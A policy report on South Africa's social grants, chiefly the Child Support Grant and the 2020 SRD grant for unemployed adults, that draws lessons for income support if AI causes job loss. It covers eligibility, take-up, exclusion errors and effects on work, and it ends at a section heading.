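# Lessons from South Africa's social grants for income support after AI job loss

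## South Africa's unemployment and its social grants

If AI permanently eliminated many jobs, governments would have to decide how to support adults who are able and willing to work but cannot find a job. South Africa already faces that decision, for reasons unrelated to AI. About a third of its labour force is unemployed, and most of them have been looking for work for more than a year. The state pays monthly cash grants to about 26 million people, roughly 40% of the population. Since 2020 the recipients have included working-age adults with almost no income, about 8 million of them in 2026.

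South Africa's experience is useful whether or not AI causes lasting job loss, because its government has already had to decide, at national scale and on a tight budget, who should get money, how much, and how to check their claims.

### Unemployment that lasts

Statistics South Africa (Stats SA), the national statistics office, put the official unemployment rate at 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, with 8.6 million people unemployed and 16.8 million employed, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). Stats SA counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, could start work, and are actively looking. The last condition leaves out another 3.7 million "discouraged" job-seekers, who could work but have stopped looking because they see little prospect of finding anything (Kathrada, *South Africa's unemployment rate rises to 33.7% in third quarter*,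 2026).

Until mid-2025, Stats SA added discouraged people back in through its expanded unemployment rate. It has since replaced that rate with a slightly wider one, LU3, which Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate* describes. LU3 also counts people who are available but not looking for some other reason, and the few who are looking but could not start yet. The switch made little difference. The old rate was 42.9% in the second quarter of 2025, and LU3 was 42.4% in the third. By the third quarter of 2026, LU3 had reached 44.0%, or 13.2 million of the about 30 million people who had work or wanted it. LU3 is the better measure for income support because people who have given up looking for work need income as much as those still looking.

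Unemployment is highest among young people and women. In late 2026 the official rate for people aged 15 to 34 was 47.3%. A year earlier, LU3 was 46.9% for women and 38.3% for men.

The share of active job-seekers in South Africa who had been out of work for more than a year rose from 65.8% in 2014 to 76.2% in 2024, according to Stats SA data cited by Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*. In EWN's *Jobs numbers improve* (2026), an economist named Skenjana compares 66% in 2015 with 80% now and concludes that unemployment is becoming structural. But the 80% appears to be the share of discouraged people among those who are available for work but outside the labour force. The 76.2% figure is therefore safer to use, though it is two years old.

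Skenjana's conclusion is sounder than the comparison behind it. Structural unemployment is lasting unemployment caused by too few suitable jobs rather than by a downturn or a lack of effort. In an ordinary recession, firms lay people off and then rehire, so most spells of unemployment are fairly short. South Africa's official unemployment rate was already 25.5% in 2014, before the pandemic, and it was 33.5% ten years later. Job growth often fails to bring the rate down. In the third quarter of 2026, employment rose by 101,000, but the unemployment rate still went up because the labour force grew by 198,000. One quarter proves little, but a decade of high unemployment is hard to explain as a temporary slump.

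### The grants

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications for grants and pays them out of tax revenue. Nearly all of the money is paid unconditionally, so recipients do not have to work, train or spend it in any particular way. The amounts below come from the February 2026 budget, as reported in SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026). The recipient numbers come from *South Africa* (Damons, 2026), an article for the news agency GroundUp.

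| Grant | Who it is for | Monthly amount, 2026/27 | Recipients, 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child Support Grant | Children in low-income households (the caregiver collects it) | R580 | 12.3 million |
| Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant | Adults aged 18 to 59 with almost no income | R370 | 8.2 million (projected) |
| Old-age grant | People aged 60 and over with low incomes | R2,400 | 4.2 million |
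| Disability grant | Adults who cannot work because of a disability | R2,400 | 1.1 million |
| Other grants | Foster children; children with severe disabilities; war veterans; grant recipients who need a carer | R1,295; R2,400; R2,420; R580 | 0.4 million |
| Total | | | 26.2 million |

The Child Support Grant figure counts children, so a caregiver with three eligible children collects three payments. The SRD figure is a projection, and Damons notes that about 300,000 fewer people are receiving that grant this year than the government had projected. The whole system cost 3.6% of GDP in 2025/26.

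At R17 to the US dollar, a round figure near the middle of the rand's range since 2020, the SRD grant is worth about $22 a month, the Child Support Grant $34 and the old-age grant $141. Those figures understate what the money buys, because many things cost less in South Africa. *Can Cash Transfers to the Unemployed Support Economic Activity?* (Bhorat, Köhler and de Villiers, 2023) valued the original SRD payment of R350 at about $50 in purchasing power, or R7 to the dollar. At that rate, the three grants are worth roughly $53, $83 and $343 a month.

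An old-age pensioner gets more than six times as much in grants as an unemployed adult, though food costs them about the same. The gap comes from an old judgement about who should earn a living, which is also why unemployed adults were excluded from the grant system entirely until 2020.

### Why unemployed adults had no grant

Before the pandemic, an able-bodied person between 18 and 59 could not get a regular grant in their own right. The disability grant was the only one meant for adults of working age. Polity's *Promises and limits* (2026) traces this exclusion to the beliefs that able-bodied adults can support themselves by working, and that giving them cash would make them dependent and discourage them from looking for a job. The first belief fits badly with a labour market in which three-quarters of job-seekers have been looking for over a year. Researchers have since been able to test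 the second on people who receive the SRD grant.

The 2020 grant took its name and part of its legal basis from an older form of Social Relief of Distress. SASSA gave out the older relief for short periods, as cash or food parcels, to people in a sudden emergency such as a flood, the death of a breadwinner or a long wait for another grant, but it did not count years of unemployment as an emergency.

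Many jobless adults must have been living partly on grants meant for someone else. Bhorat and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of South Africans live in a household that receives a child or old-age grant. A pension of R2,400 helps a household with two unemployed adult children, but it was not set at that level with them in mind. Jobless adults who lived alone, or only with people who had no grant either, did not have even this support. Section 27(1)(c) of the Constitution gives everyone a right of access to social security, including appropriate social assistance for people who cannot support themselves and their dependants. Campaigners later relied on that right when they challenged the SRD grant's rules in court.

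Richer countries usually fill this gap with unemployment insurance. In South Africa, workers and their employers pay into the Unemployment Insurance Fund, and only people who have contributed can claim. Howson and colleagues report that in 2022 less than 1% of working-age people without jobs had access to its benefits.

The other 99% include students, people caring for family and others who were not looking for work, but the fund also reaches few job-seekers. In late 2026 about 25.6 million people were either unemployed or outside the labour force, and 1% of them is 256,000. Even if all 256,000 were actively looking for work, the fund would be reaching about 3 in every 100 unemployed people.

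The design of the fund accounts for most of this. Claims depend on recent work in the formal sector, which rules out young people who have never had a job. It also rules out most people who lose informal work, and about 4.5 million of the 16.8 million employed South Africans work outside the formal sector. *What the South African State does for the poor*, a brief from the Helen Suzman Foundation, a think tank, notes that the fund also excludes anyone working under 24 hours a month, and describes the benefits as short-term payouts for people who fall out of work. People who once qualified have often used up their benefits long before they find another job.

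Bhorat and Oosthuizen (2026), in *Social protection in South Africa*, conclude that high unemployment limits how far social insurance can reach, which is why the country relies so heavily on tax-funded grants. Insurance works by pooling a risk that affects a minority of contributors for a limited time. When a third of the labour force is out of work, mostly for years, too few people pay in and too many need to draw out. A legal study, *Social Security Protection for Workers in the Informal Economy*, proposes flexible contributions so that informal workers can join the insurance fund, alongside a basic income grant limited to people on low incomes. Flexible contributions would help people who have some work to lose, but would do little for the long-term unemployed, who have no earnings to contribute from.

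### Poverty lines

Whether R370 is a lot or a little depends on what a person needs, and South African debates about grants nearly always measure that against three official poverty lines. Stats SA updates them every year. The current ones, in Stats SA's *National Poverty Lines* (2026), date from August 2026 and use May 2026 prices, per person per month:

- The food poverty line, R868, is the cost of enough food to supply 2,100 kilocalories a day.
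- The lower-bound poverty line, R1,457, adds what the very poorest households spend on things other than food.
- The upper-bound poverty line, R2,962, adds what households spend on other things once they can also afford enough food.

Stats SA based the food poverty line on 46 foods commonly bought by households in the second- to sixth-poorest tenths. It left out the poorest tenth because their shopping reflects severe deprivation more than ordinary needs. The included households bought enough of these foods to supply only 1,211 kilocalories a day, so Stats SA scaled the cost up to 2,100 kilocalories, which gave a line of R777 in 2023. It has since raised the line with food prices.

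The other two lines differ in which households' spending Stats SA uses to set the non-food amount. For the lower-bound line, it uses households whose total spending is about equal to the food line. They could just afford enough food if they bought nothing else, but they also need transport, clothes and soap, so they go short of food to pay for them. For the upper-bound line, it uses households whose spending on food alone reaches the food line, so they can afford both enough food and other necessities.

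The SRD grant is 43% of the food poverty line, so an adult with no other income cannot buy enough food with it. The Child Support Grant is 67% of that line. The old-age grant is well above the lower-bound line but below the upper-bound one. Stats SA warns that it did not design the lines for setting grant amounts or deciding who qualifies, though it accepts that they can inform such decisions.

### Means tests, take-up and error

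All the main grants except the foster care grant are means-tested, so they go only to people whose income, or income and assets, fall below a set level. Applying the test requires finding out what each applicant earns, which is difficult where much work is informal and paid in cash.

Paying someone who earns too much to qualify is an inclusion error, and refusing or failing to pay someone who meets the rules is an exclusion error. Tighter checks tend to reduce inclusion errors but increase exclusion errors, because a check strict enough to catch most people hiding income will also wrongly reject some who have none. Howson and colleagues argue that exclusion errors are much worse, since they leave people without money they are entitled to and may need for food. A finance ministry concerned with wasted spending may well consider inclusion errors worse, and much of the argument over South Africa's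 grants stems from this disagreement.

Take-up is the share of entitled people who receive a benefit. It falls when entitled people are refused, never hear of a grant, have no phone to apply with, or give up halfway through a form. It does not count people whom the rules exclude. If the income limit is below the food poverty line, some people who cannot afford enough to eat will be ineligible, and refusing them does not count as an error. The official error rate can therefore be low even when many hungry people get nothing.

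Targeted programmes in other countries also miss many of the people they are meant to reach. Howson and colleagues cite a review of 38 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, each aimed at the poorest quarter or less of some group. The share of intended recipients who got nothing ranged from 44% in Brazil's Bolsa Família to 97% in a Rwandan scheme, and exceeded 70% in 12 programmes.

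## The Child Support Grant: a small payment that grew over 25 years

The Child Support Grant misses a smaller share of its intended recipients than any of those 38 programmes. About 17% of eligible children went without it in 2020, the latest year with a full estimate, according to UNICEF's *An Update Study on the Exclusion Error Rate* (2023). The comparison somewhat overstates the grant's success, because roughly six in ten children qualify for it, and reaching most of a population is easier than finding its poorest quarter. The grant also took a long time to reach this coverage. In 2000, two years after the first payments, about nine in ten eligible children were not receiving it.

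### From R100 for small children to a grant up to 18

The Lund Committee, a government commission led by the social policy researcher Francie Lund, proposed the grant in the mid-1990s. The grant replaced the state maintenance grant, an apartheid-era payment with about 400,000 beneficiaries, few of them African. According to *Female Labour Force Participation and the Child Support Grant in South Africa* (Eyal and Woolard, 2010), the new grant was meant to end racial and gender inequality in family support, reach poor children in any kind of household, improve nutrition in the earliest years, and be easy to expand to very large numbers of recipients.

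Payments began in April 1998 at R100 a month for each child under seven. The government originally tied the amount to the minimum cost of feeding and clothing a child, according to *Income poverty, unemployment and social grants* (Hall, 2025). The money goes to whoever mainly looks after the child, usually the mother but sometimes a grandmother or an aunt.

The grant grew slowly at first, reaching only about 34,500 children in 1999. Tondini (2022), in *The Lasting Labor-Market Effects of Cash Transfers*, attributes the slow start to administrative trouble, confusion and a lack of political will. As late as 2003, welfare offices were short of staff and vital equipment, and caregivers could expect to wait three months or more for the grant.

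From 2003 the government raised the age limit in seven steps and increased the amount as it went. The figures below are Tondini's.

| From | For children under | Monthly amount | Amount in 2010 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 7 | R100 | R185 |
| 2003 | 9 | R160 | R218 |
| 2004 | 11 | R170 | R234 |
| 2005 | 14 | R180 | R242 |
| 2009 | 15 | R240 | R250 |
| 2010 | 16 | R250 | R250 |
| 2011 | 17 | R260 | R248 |
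| 2012 | 18 | R280 | R252 |

The steps of 2003 to 2005 brought in many families that had never had the grant. Later steps mostly continued payments to children who already received it. SASSA was paying 7.9 million grants in 2006/07 and 13.1 million by March 2025. The share of children living below the food poverty line fell from 53% in 2003 to 33% in 2019, and Hall attributes this fall mainly to the grant's growing reach. The share jumped during the pandemic and was still 37% in 2024.

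### How a caregiver applies

People apply for the SRD grant online. The Child Support Grant usually takes a trip to a SASSA office, and some work beforehand:

1. The caregiver registers the child's birth with the Department of Home Affairs, which issues a birth certificate.
2. She gathers her own identity document, her spouse's if she is married, and some evidence of what they earn. A sworn statement that they earn less than the limit has generally been enough.
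3. She takes the papers to SASSA, which now also checks her biometrics against Home Affairs records.
4. SASSA compares her income with the limit, which is ten times the grant for a single caregiver and twenty times for a couple. In 2026 that is R5,800 or R11,600 a month.
5. If she qualifies, SASSA pays her every month until the child turns 18.

SASSA opened an online portal in September 2020, but it has made little difference. UNICEF found that many applicants still had to get their documents certified in person, in the same places where SASSA already had offices.

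For most of the grant's history, the income limit had little effect. Lund meant it to discourage richer applicants, not to be a strict cutoff, and Tondini found very little evidence that officials applied it before 2008. It stayed at R800 a month in towns and R1,100 in the countryside for ten years while prices rose. The government then more than doubled it in late 2008, but the number of grants did not jump, which suggests that officials had not been turning many people away for earning too much.

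Accepting applicants' own statements of their income is cheap and quick, but it lets in some who earn too much. The income limit also discourages some people who qualify from applying. In 2017, 22% of eligible caregivers who had not applied said it was because their income was too high.

SASSA now relies much less on the caregiver's word. National Treasury has attached conditions to SASSA's budget, and the agency screens recipients against government and third-party databases. Damons reports that when a check flags someone, SASSA suspends the grant and texts the phone number it has on file. The caregiver must then go to an office to complete a review, or the grant lapses. Someone who has changed her number may learn of the review only when the money stops. Nearly 115,000 Child Support Grants lapsed this way in the 2025/26 financial year.

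In GroundUp's *Activists criticise social grant "savings"* (2026), SASSA's spokesperson said missed review appointments were the most common reason for suspending grants. Missing an appointment doesn't show that a caregiver earns too much, so National Treasury's assurance that nobody below the income limit will lose a grant holds only if every eligible caregiver hears about the review and can get to the appointment. SASSA does let people reschedule and gives them grace periods, and they can appeal to an independent tribunal.

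### Who misses out

Take-up was about 10% in 2000 and 63% in 2005, according to estimates that Eyal and Woolard cite. UNICEF's figures are 76% in 2011, 83% in 2014, 87% in 2019 and 83% in 2020. In 2020, 10.3 million eligible children received the grant and 2.2 million did not. UNICEF attributes the 2020 drop to the pandemic, which made more children eligible by cutting families' earnings and also made it harder to reach a SASSA office.

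These figures are approximate. The researchers used parents' earnings recorded in a national household survey to judge who qualified. When the survey had no information on a child's caregiver, they counted the child only if he or she received the grant. This raises the take-up estimate, and it could affect many children because a fifth of South African children live with neither parent. SASSA was also paying nearly 13 million grants in March 2021, so the survey evidently missed some recipients or put their families above the income limit.

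Babies are the most likely to miss out on the grant. In 2020, 48% of eligible infants under one did not get it, compared with 12% of five-year-olds. Officials told UNICEF's researchers that mothers traditionally stay at home for up to three months after giving birth, and that many wait to choose a name, which delays the birth certificate. Mothers who leave hospital with a certificate often lack the other papers they need to apply.

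The grant's benefits are greatest early in life. A 2007 study by Agüero, Carter and Woolard compared children who had the grant for at least two-thirds of their first three years with children who had it for only 1% of that time. The first group scored 0.25 higher on the standard measure of height for age.

Almost everyone knows about the grant. In 2017, fewer than 0.2% of eligible caregivers who had not applied said they had never heard of it, while 22%, or about 220,000 people, lacked the documents. According to the Children's Institute's *LifeStart* project, missing identity documents and birth certificates are the most common barrier to getting the grant early. SASSA accepts substitutes, such as a sworn statement from a reputable person, but UNICEF suspects that many applicants do not know this.

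Teenage mothers are more likely to lack the necessary documents. Nearly 39% of eligible children with mothers under 20 did not receive the grant in 2020, about twice the share for mothers over 30. Some of that gap must reflect the children's ages, since teenagers' children are mostly babies. But a young mother may also have no identity document, and without one she cannot register the birth. Damons describes a boy in Cape Town whose 17-year-old mother had no identity document when he was born. He is now 15, and his grandmother, who has raised him since he was eight months old, has spent more than a decade trying to get him a birth certificate. In 2026 two organisations asked the Western Cape High Court to order Home Affairs to clear its backlog of late registrations, which they say affects at least 33,000 people. Home Affairs replied that the backlog was unavoidable and not systemic, and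 that the department had reduced it significantly.

The number of infants on the grant has since fallen every year, from 658,000 in March 2020 to 420,000 in 2025 and 366,000 in 2026. Lockdown explains the first drop, because Home Affairs withdrew the staff who registered births in hospitals and clinics, but not the drops over the next five years. Fewer births may account for some of the decline, but Hall doubts that births are falling fast enough to explain it all. She told GroundUp in 2024 (*Researchers raise alarm about access to Child Support Grant*) that the steepest drops were in Gauteng and the Western Cape, where population models show the child population growing fastest.

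Hall also thought at the time that birth registration had recovered after lockdown, which left the decline unexplained. Newer figures from the South African Child Gauge, the Children's Institute's annual report, partly explain it. Home Affairs registered a fifth fewer babies before their first birthday in 2024 than in 2021, and in 2025 it had 116 staff to cover 293 health facilities. Hall proposes registering pregnant women in advance, so that payment starts as soon as the birth is registered.

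Nobody has published a full take-up estimate for any year since 2020. The number of children on the grant has dropped by about 800,000 since March 2025, to 12.3 million, and child poverty has not fallen enough to explain this. Take-up is therefore probably lower now than in 2020, when it was 83%.

### The school attendance rule

When the government opened the grant to older teenagers, around 2010, it also told caregivers that school-age children had to be enrolled in school and attending. The rule had almost no force, because if a child dropped out, officials were to keep paying and send a social worker to find out why. Researchers still treat the grant as unconditional. For example, Pillay, Allison and Bankart (2024), in *The long-run effects of cash transfers on labour market outcomes*, state that school attendance is not a condition of receiving it.

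Officials told UNICEF's researchers that some teenagers and their caregivers wrongly thought that leaving school disqualified them from the grant. They gave this as one reason why exclusion rises again at 16 and 17, to 16% and 20%. Hall lists proof of school enrolment among the papers that caregivers fail to produce, although they do not need it. The school condition kept some children off the grant even though it carried no penalty, and teenagers who have left school are likely to be among the poorer ones.

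The grant seems to have kept children in school. Pillay Bell (2020), in *The impacts of unconditional cash transfers on schooling*, compared teenagers born at slightly different times as the age limit rose from 14 to 18. Those who could get the grant in adolescence were more likely to be enrolled and completed more schooling. The gains were largest for girls, rural children and those with the weakest numeracy. Some families thought the grant required school attendance, so part of the gain may have come from that belief rather than the cash.

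### Mothers' work

A cash grant could lead a mother to work less, or to hold out for a better job, because she needs the wage less. It could also help her find work by covering the taxi fares and childcare she needs to look for it. Comparing mothers with and without the grant cannot on its own show which happens, because mothers who get it are poorer to begin with. Most studies therefore use the changing age limits. A mother whose youngest child just missed the cut-off is much like one whose child just made it, so a sharp difference in their later work probably comes from the grant.

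Eyal and Woolard (2011), in *Throwing the Book at the CSG* (Child Support Grant), studied black mothers aged 20 to 45 whose youngest child was within two years of the grant's age limit. In 2002, when the limit was seven, they compared mothers of five- and six-year-olds with mothers of seven- and eight-year-olds, about 2,400 women in that year's survey. Mothers who began receiving the grant in their twenties were 15% more likely to have a job and 9% more likely to be in the labour force. It is unclear whether 15% means a relative increase or 15 percentage points. About a third of the mothers studied had jobs, so a relative increase would mean about 5 more working mothers in every 100, while a percentage-point increase would mean 15 more.

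The finding is also fragile. In their August 2010 draft, using the same kind of sample, Eyal and Woolard called the effect "indeterminate", though they did find large employment gains in low-income households. They also warned that school entry could distort the method's results, because children start school at about seven, which frees their mothers to work at the same age at which the grant used to stop.

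Tondini's design avoids that problem and uses much larger samples. When the age limit rose to 14, mothers whose youngest child was born between July 1992 and June 1993 could draw the grant for about a year, worth about $400 in total, while mothers whose youngest child was a year older got almost nothing. Mothers tend to work more as their children grow. To keep this from distorting the result, Tondini fitted a trend across children's birth years on each side of the cutoff and measured the jump between the two. The data came from the 2001 and 2011 censuses and a large 2007 survey, and covered Black and Coloured mothers (Coloured is the official South African term for people of mixed ancestry).

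Married mothers showed no response in any year, but relatively few of them had taken up the grant. For single mothers, Tondini found these differences, in percentage points, between those whose children qualified and those whose children did not:

| | In the labour force | Unemployed and looking | Employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, before the grant reached them | +0.1 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| 2007, just after | +3.1 | +3.8 | −0.7 |
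| 2011, about five years after | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

Only the 2007 rises in labour force participation and job search are statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates cover all single mothers whose children qualified, but only about 30% of them drew the grant. If the whole effect came from recipients, job search among them rose by about 13 percentage points. The grant led more women to look for work, and there is no sign that it led them to stop working. But five years later they were no more likely to have a job, and they were 0.7 percentage points less likely to be doing low-skilled farm work.

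The null result for jobs is imprecise. By the same arithmetic, Tondini's margin of error for 2011 allows for a gain or loss in employment of up to about 6 percentage points among the women who drew the grant. The income data were even less precise, and would have shown a lasting gain only if it was larger than the grant itself.

Tondini's explanation is that job search in South Africa is expensive because apartheid planners moved Black and Coloured people far from the city centres where most jobs are. Cash removes that obstacle, but others remain. Consistent with this, transport subsidies in an Ethiopian experiment increased job search, but the gains in employment faded. Help that gave employers better information about applicants had lasting effects. In South Africa, encouraging job-seekers to use reference letters raised women's employment.

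Other researchers have found that the grant reduces work. Scarlato and d'Agostino (2019) also used a change in the age limit, with data from a national panel survey, and concluded that the grant made parents less likely to be employed and had mixed effects on whether they looked for work. Bengtsson (2012), cited by Tondini, found lower earnings.

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different people. Eyal and Woolard's largest effect is for women in their twenties, who often have small children and might use the grant to pay for childcare. Tondini's mothers had no child younger than about 12, so childcare was not keeping them from work, and they had received the grant for only about a year. Scarlato and d'Agostino studied both mothers and fathers and found that the effects differed a good deal between them. The choice of method also matters, and even one author's results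 can change between drafts. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Informality* (2017), an earlier draft of Tondini's study, reported that the grant led more mothers into formal jobs, but the published version does not include this finding. Tondini's published results deserve the most weight because the samples are the largest and the two groups of mothers looked similar before the grant reached them.

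### Children's work as adults

The oldest children who qualified are now well into adulthood. Pillay and colleagues, economists at the South African Reserve Bank and Harvard, tested whether the grant had changed their working lives. They used 13,764 observations of African adults aged 24 to 29 from five rounds of a national panel survey between 2008 and 2017. In the early rounds, nobody of that age had ever been eligible. By 2017, all of the 24-year-olds and some of those aged 25 and 26 had been, but nobody aged 27 to 29 had. The researchers measured whether the gap between the younger and older groups changed as eligible people entered the younger group.

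Overall, eligibility for the grant in childhood was associated with labour force participation 1.4 points lower, employment 1.7 points higher and monthly wages about R290 higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Among men, however, participation was 8.7 points lower, and each extra year of eligibility was associated with a monthly wage about R460 lower. Pillay and colleagues do not explain the results for men. Earlier South African studies had found that grants had weak or no effects on boys' health and schooling, but not harmful ones.

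The result for men may be real, but it deserves caution. Only four of the 36 tests across men, women, town and countryside found significant effects, all for men. Three of those are the same participation effect measured in different ways. The fourth, an effect on wages, is weak and appears on only one of the three measures of eligibility.

The overall null result is also weak evidence about children who grow up on the grant today. Everyone in the study was born before the grant existed, so none received it as babies. They were eligible in broken spells of six years at most, at a time when take-up was low. Mexico's Progresa programme, which did require school attendance, had clearer long-run benefits. Young people with seven years of exposure gained almost three extra years of schooling and were more likely to have jobs. The attendance rule, the longer exposure or a labour market with more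 jobs might explain the difference.

### What R580 buys

All this evidence concerns a small payment. In 2010 one grant came to 15–20% of the median wage for Black and Coloured women, and fewer than 7% of employed women earned less than that, so hardly anyone could have given up a job to live on it. The larger old-age grant does appear to reduce work. Pillay and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate that it cut labour supply by 8.4 percentage points for men and 12.6 for women, though pensions are largely meant to help people stop working.

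The Child Support Grant has kept up with general inflation, but food prices have risen faster. Damons reports that the grant was worth R555 in 2006/07, in 2026 prices, and is R580 now. In early 2011 it was R260 and covered 78% of the food poverty line. By 2024 it was R530 and covered 67%. When the government set the current amount, the Universal Basic Income Coalition, a campaign group, pointed out that R580 was 32% below the food poverty line, which was then R855. It is 33% below the current line.

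The child may not get all of the grant, either. Eyal and Woolard cite a survey in which about half of recipient households pooled the grant with their other income, and where nobody has a job, the grant may be most of the household's income. Hall wants the government to raise the grant to the food poverty line. The extra R288 a month for 12.3 million children would cost about R42 billion a year, on top of the R290 billion the government will spend on all grants this year.

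## The SRD grant of 2020: a new payment for unemployed adults in an emergency

The SRD grant was reaching about 6 million adults within eight months, while the Child Support Grant reached only about 34,500 children a year after its launch. SASSA did this while its offices were closed, and it had no list of the people it was supposed to pay and no experience with online grant applications. But it also refused many people who qualified, and until August 2021 the rules excluded millions of mothers.

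In late March 2020 the government confined people to their homes except for essential shopping. Employment fell by as much as 2 million, or about 15%, according to *Social Protection in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gronbach, Seekings and Megannon, 2022). Workers registered with the Unemployment Insurance Fund could get part of their lost wages through their employers, but informal workers and people who were already out of work could not.

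On 21 April President Cyril Ramaphosa announced R50 billion for social grants. About R30 billion went to temporary top-ups for people already on a grant. Most of the rest went to a new payment of R350 a month for unemployed adults, which was planned to last six months. R350 was 60% of the food poverty line at the time.

### Applying by phone

SASSA's computer system for grants had no place for healthy adults aged 18 to 59, and the rules required an official to be present when someone applied. A ministerial direction lifted that requirement, and private companies built three ways to apply:

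- A USSD menu, which works on any cellphone by dialling a short code and needs no data. It was free, and 80% of applicants used it.
- A WhatsApp service, which 12.5% used.
- A website and email address, which 7.5% used.

Applicants gave their name, address, phone number and identity number. All three application channels worked only in English, and none put applicants in touch with an official who could help. Gronbach and colleagues interviewed a 52-year-old widow in the rural Eastern Cape who spent months asking others to help her apply, then gave up.

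After an application arrived, the checks ran as follows:

1. SASSA removed duplicates and incomplete forms.
2. It compared the applicant's details with the national population register.
3. It searched its own grant records, the Unemployment Insurance Fund's database, the list of the state student aid scheme and the government payroll.
4. The tax authority looked for signs that an employer was deducting income tax from the applicant's pay.
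5. If none of these searches found a reason to refuse, SASSA approved the application and asked how the person wanted to receive the money.

At first, SASSA did not measure applicants' income. It approved people who were missing from lists of those with other support, so a street trader with decent cash earnings could qualify. In a March 2021 phone survey, 37% of recipients said they were working, though some may have found work after being approved. Officials had considered checking applicants' bank accounts but dropped the idea as too costly and complex. From August 2020 SASSA checked the accounts only of people who appealed, and in 2022 it extended the check to everyone.

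### The first payments

SASSA could pay the top-ups without any of this work because it already knew who the recipients were and how to reach them. In May 2020, the month after the announcement, it began adding R300 to each of 12.8 million Child Support Grants and R250 to each of 5.2 million other grants. New applicants waited much longer. The dates and figures below come from Gronbach and colleagues.

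| Date | Progress of the SRD grant |
|---|---|
| 11 May 2020 | Applications open, and 3.5 million arrive within three days |
| 27 May 2020 | Submissions pass 13 million, of which 6.3 million are valid; SASSA has refused 1.5 million and paid 37,777 people |
| End of July 2020 | Recipients have opened 3.4 million accounts with Postbank, the Post Office's banking arm |
| December 2020 | About 6 million people receive the grant each month, and total payments reach R15.6 billion |
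| 30 April 2021 | The grant lapses after about 10 million applications and more than R20 billion in payments |
| 6 August 2021 | Applications reopen, and more than 5 million arrive within five days |
| Late September 2021 | SASSA has approved 8.3 million applications and paid 5.6 million people |

Howson and colleagues give a much lower figure of 3.1 million recipients at the end of 2020, or 13.4% of working-age people without jobs. That count probably leaves out recipients who had some work, so SASSA's payment records are a better guide to the programme's size.

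Much of the early delay came after approval. Setting up a system for National Treasury to verify bank details took three weeks. About 123,000 people then failed the check, mostly because they had mistyped a number or given someone else's account. Government departments also sent SASSA their databases on hard drives and memory sticks delivered by hand.

Workers with registered jobs got far more than SRD grant recipients. The emergency wage scheme paid R63 billion to 5.4 million employees over 16 months, or about R11,700 each, while the SRD grant paid about R3,300 per recipient in its first year.

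### Collecting the money

An expert team had advised the government to rely on mobile payments, because more than a fifth of households had no member with a bank account. SASSA let applicants receive the money in their own bank account, withdraw it from an ATM with a code sent to their phone, or collect it in cash at a post office.

The phone option did not work. Most people who chose it failed a check that the phone number was registered in their own name, and SASSA had not reached an agreement with the banks. In October 2021, 1.5 million people were still waiting to be paid by phone, and Howson and colleagues report that the option was still not running in May 2023. Togo, Namibia, Madagascar and Kenya had all started mobile payments within one or two months of their first lockdowns.

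About 70% of recipients therefore had to collect cash from a Post Office that was already short of money and staff. Gronbach and colleagues interviewed 41 people in Khayelitsha, a Cape Town township, and rural Mount Frere. The rural interviewees spent R50 to R160 on each return trip, up to 46% of the grant. One man got up at two in the morning to queue and received his money at three in the afternoon. Another left a copy of his identity document with post office staff at their request and later learned that someone had withdrawn his grant that day. Still, 91% to 99% of approved applicants received their money each month.

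### Wrong refusals and the "33% error rate"

SASSA's method worked only if the lists were accurate. By early June 2020, as many as 70% of its refusals reportedly came from an incorrect or outdated copy of the unemployment insurance database. Some people in the database had not worked for years, and others had once failed to collect a payment and stayed on file. SASSA reviewed these cases, found that 900,000 people might qualify, and texted them to ask for their bank details. The student aid list had a similar fault because it included everyone who had ever applied, even those who never received aid.

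SASSA did not tell applicants why it had refused them. They could appeal by email within 15 days, but an appeal only put the application through the same databases again, and applicants could not add evidence.

By the end of the first round, SASSA had refused just over a third of about 10 million applications. *Simulation of options to replace the special COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress* (Goldman, Bassier and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about 15% of eligible applicants, and no more than 30%, were wrongly refused. Howson and colleagues cite that paper for a much higher figure, writing that almost all of the refusals, about 33% of applications, were mistaken.

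Goldman and colleagues used data from the second round. In August 2021 SASSA approved 64% of about 13 million applications and refused 29%. It based 48% of the refusals on unemployment insurance records and 33% on tax records. The tax records were more obviously outdated. In September 2021 they covered the year from March 2020 to February 2021, so a worker who lost a job in April 2020 still appeared as employed 17 months later. Employers also sometimes failed to update insurance records when they replaced a worker.

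The 15% estimate assumes that every refusal based on tax records was wrong. Those refusals made up about 10% of all applications. The paper's model implies that roughly one in eight approved applicants did not qualify, so SASSA rightly approved about 56% of all applicants. Wrong refusals were then about 10 out of every 66 eligible applicants, or 15%. If every refusal based on insurance records was wrong too, the share rises to 30%.

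The paper's figure of about one in three comes from a separate calculation. In a national labour survey, 7.5% of adults without a formal job had held one three months earlier. If that rate held for each of six quarters, 37% would have had a formal job at some point in those 18 months, and old records could have disqualified them. This probably overstates the problem, because the rate is an average. Most South African job-seekers have been out of work for over a year, and they are much less likely than others to have held a job recently. On the other hand, many people lost their jobs in the pandemic just before they applied.

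The "33% error rate" therefore seems to confuse the share of applications that SASSA refused with a worst-case estimate of the share of eligible people it wrongly refused. The paper's preferred estimate is that about a third of refusals were mistakes, and even its upper bound is about four-fifths. The claim that "almost all" refusals were mistakes cannot be right for the first round either, because 24% of those refusals went to people who already had another grant, which SASSA's records showed reliably.

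More people missed out on the grant because they never applied than because they were wrongly refused. Goldman and colleagues estimate that about 22 million adults met the rules as SASSA applied them, but only 13 million applied in August 2021. About 9 million therefore did not apply, while 1.2 to 3.1 million were wrongly refused. Some of the 9 million had informal earnings or family support and may not have wanted the grant. If only people with personal incomes below the food poverty line are counted, about 17 million were eligible, and at least 4 million of them did not apply. Gronbach and colleagues found no sign that rural people were less likely to apply, but their telephone survey could not reach people without phones.

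Asylum seekers and holders of special permits from Lesotho, Angola and Zimbabwe could not get the grant until a court ordered the government in June 2020 to include them. The application system accepted only 13-digit South African identity numbers, so SASSA had to build a separate portal for them, which opened in August.

### Mothers left out

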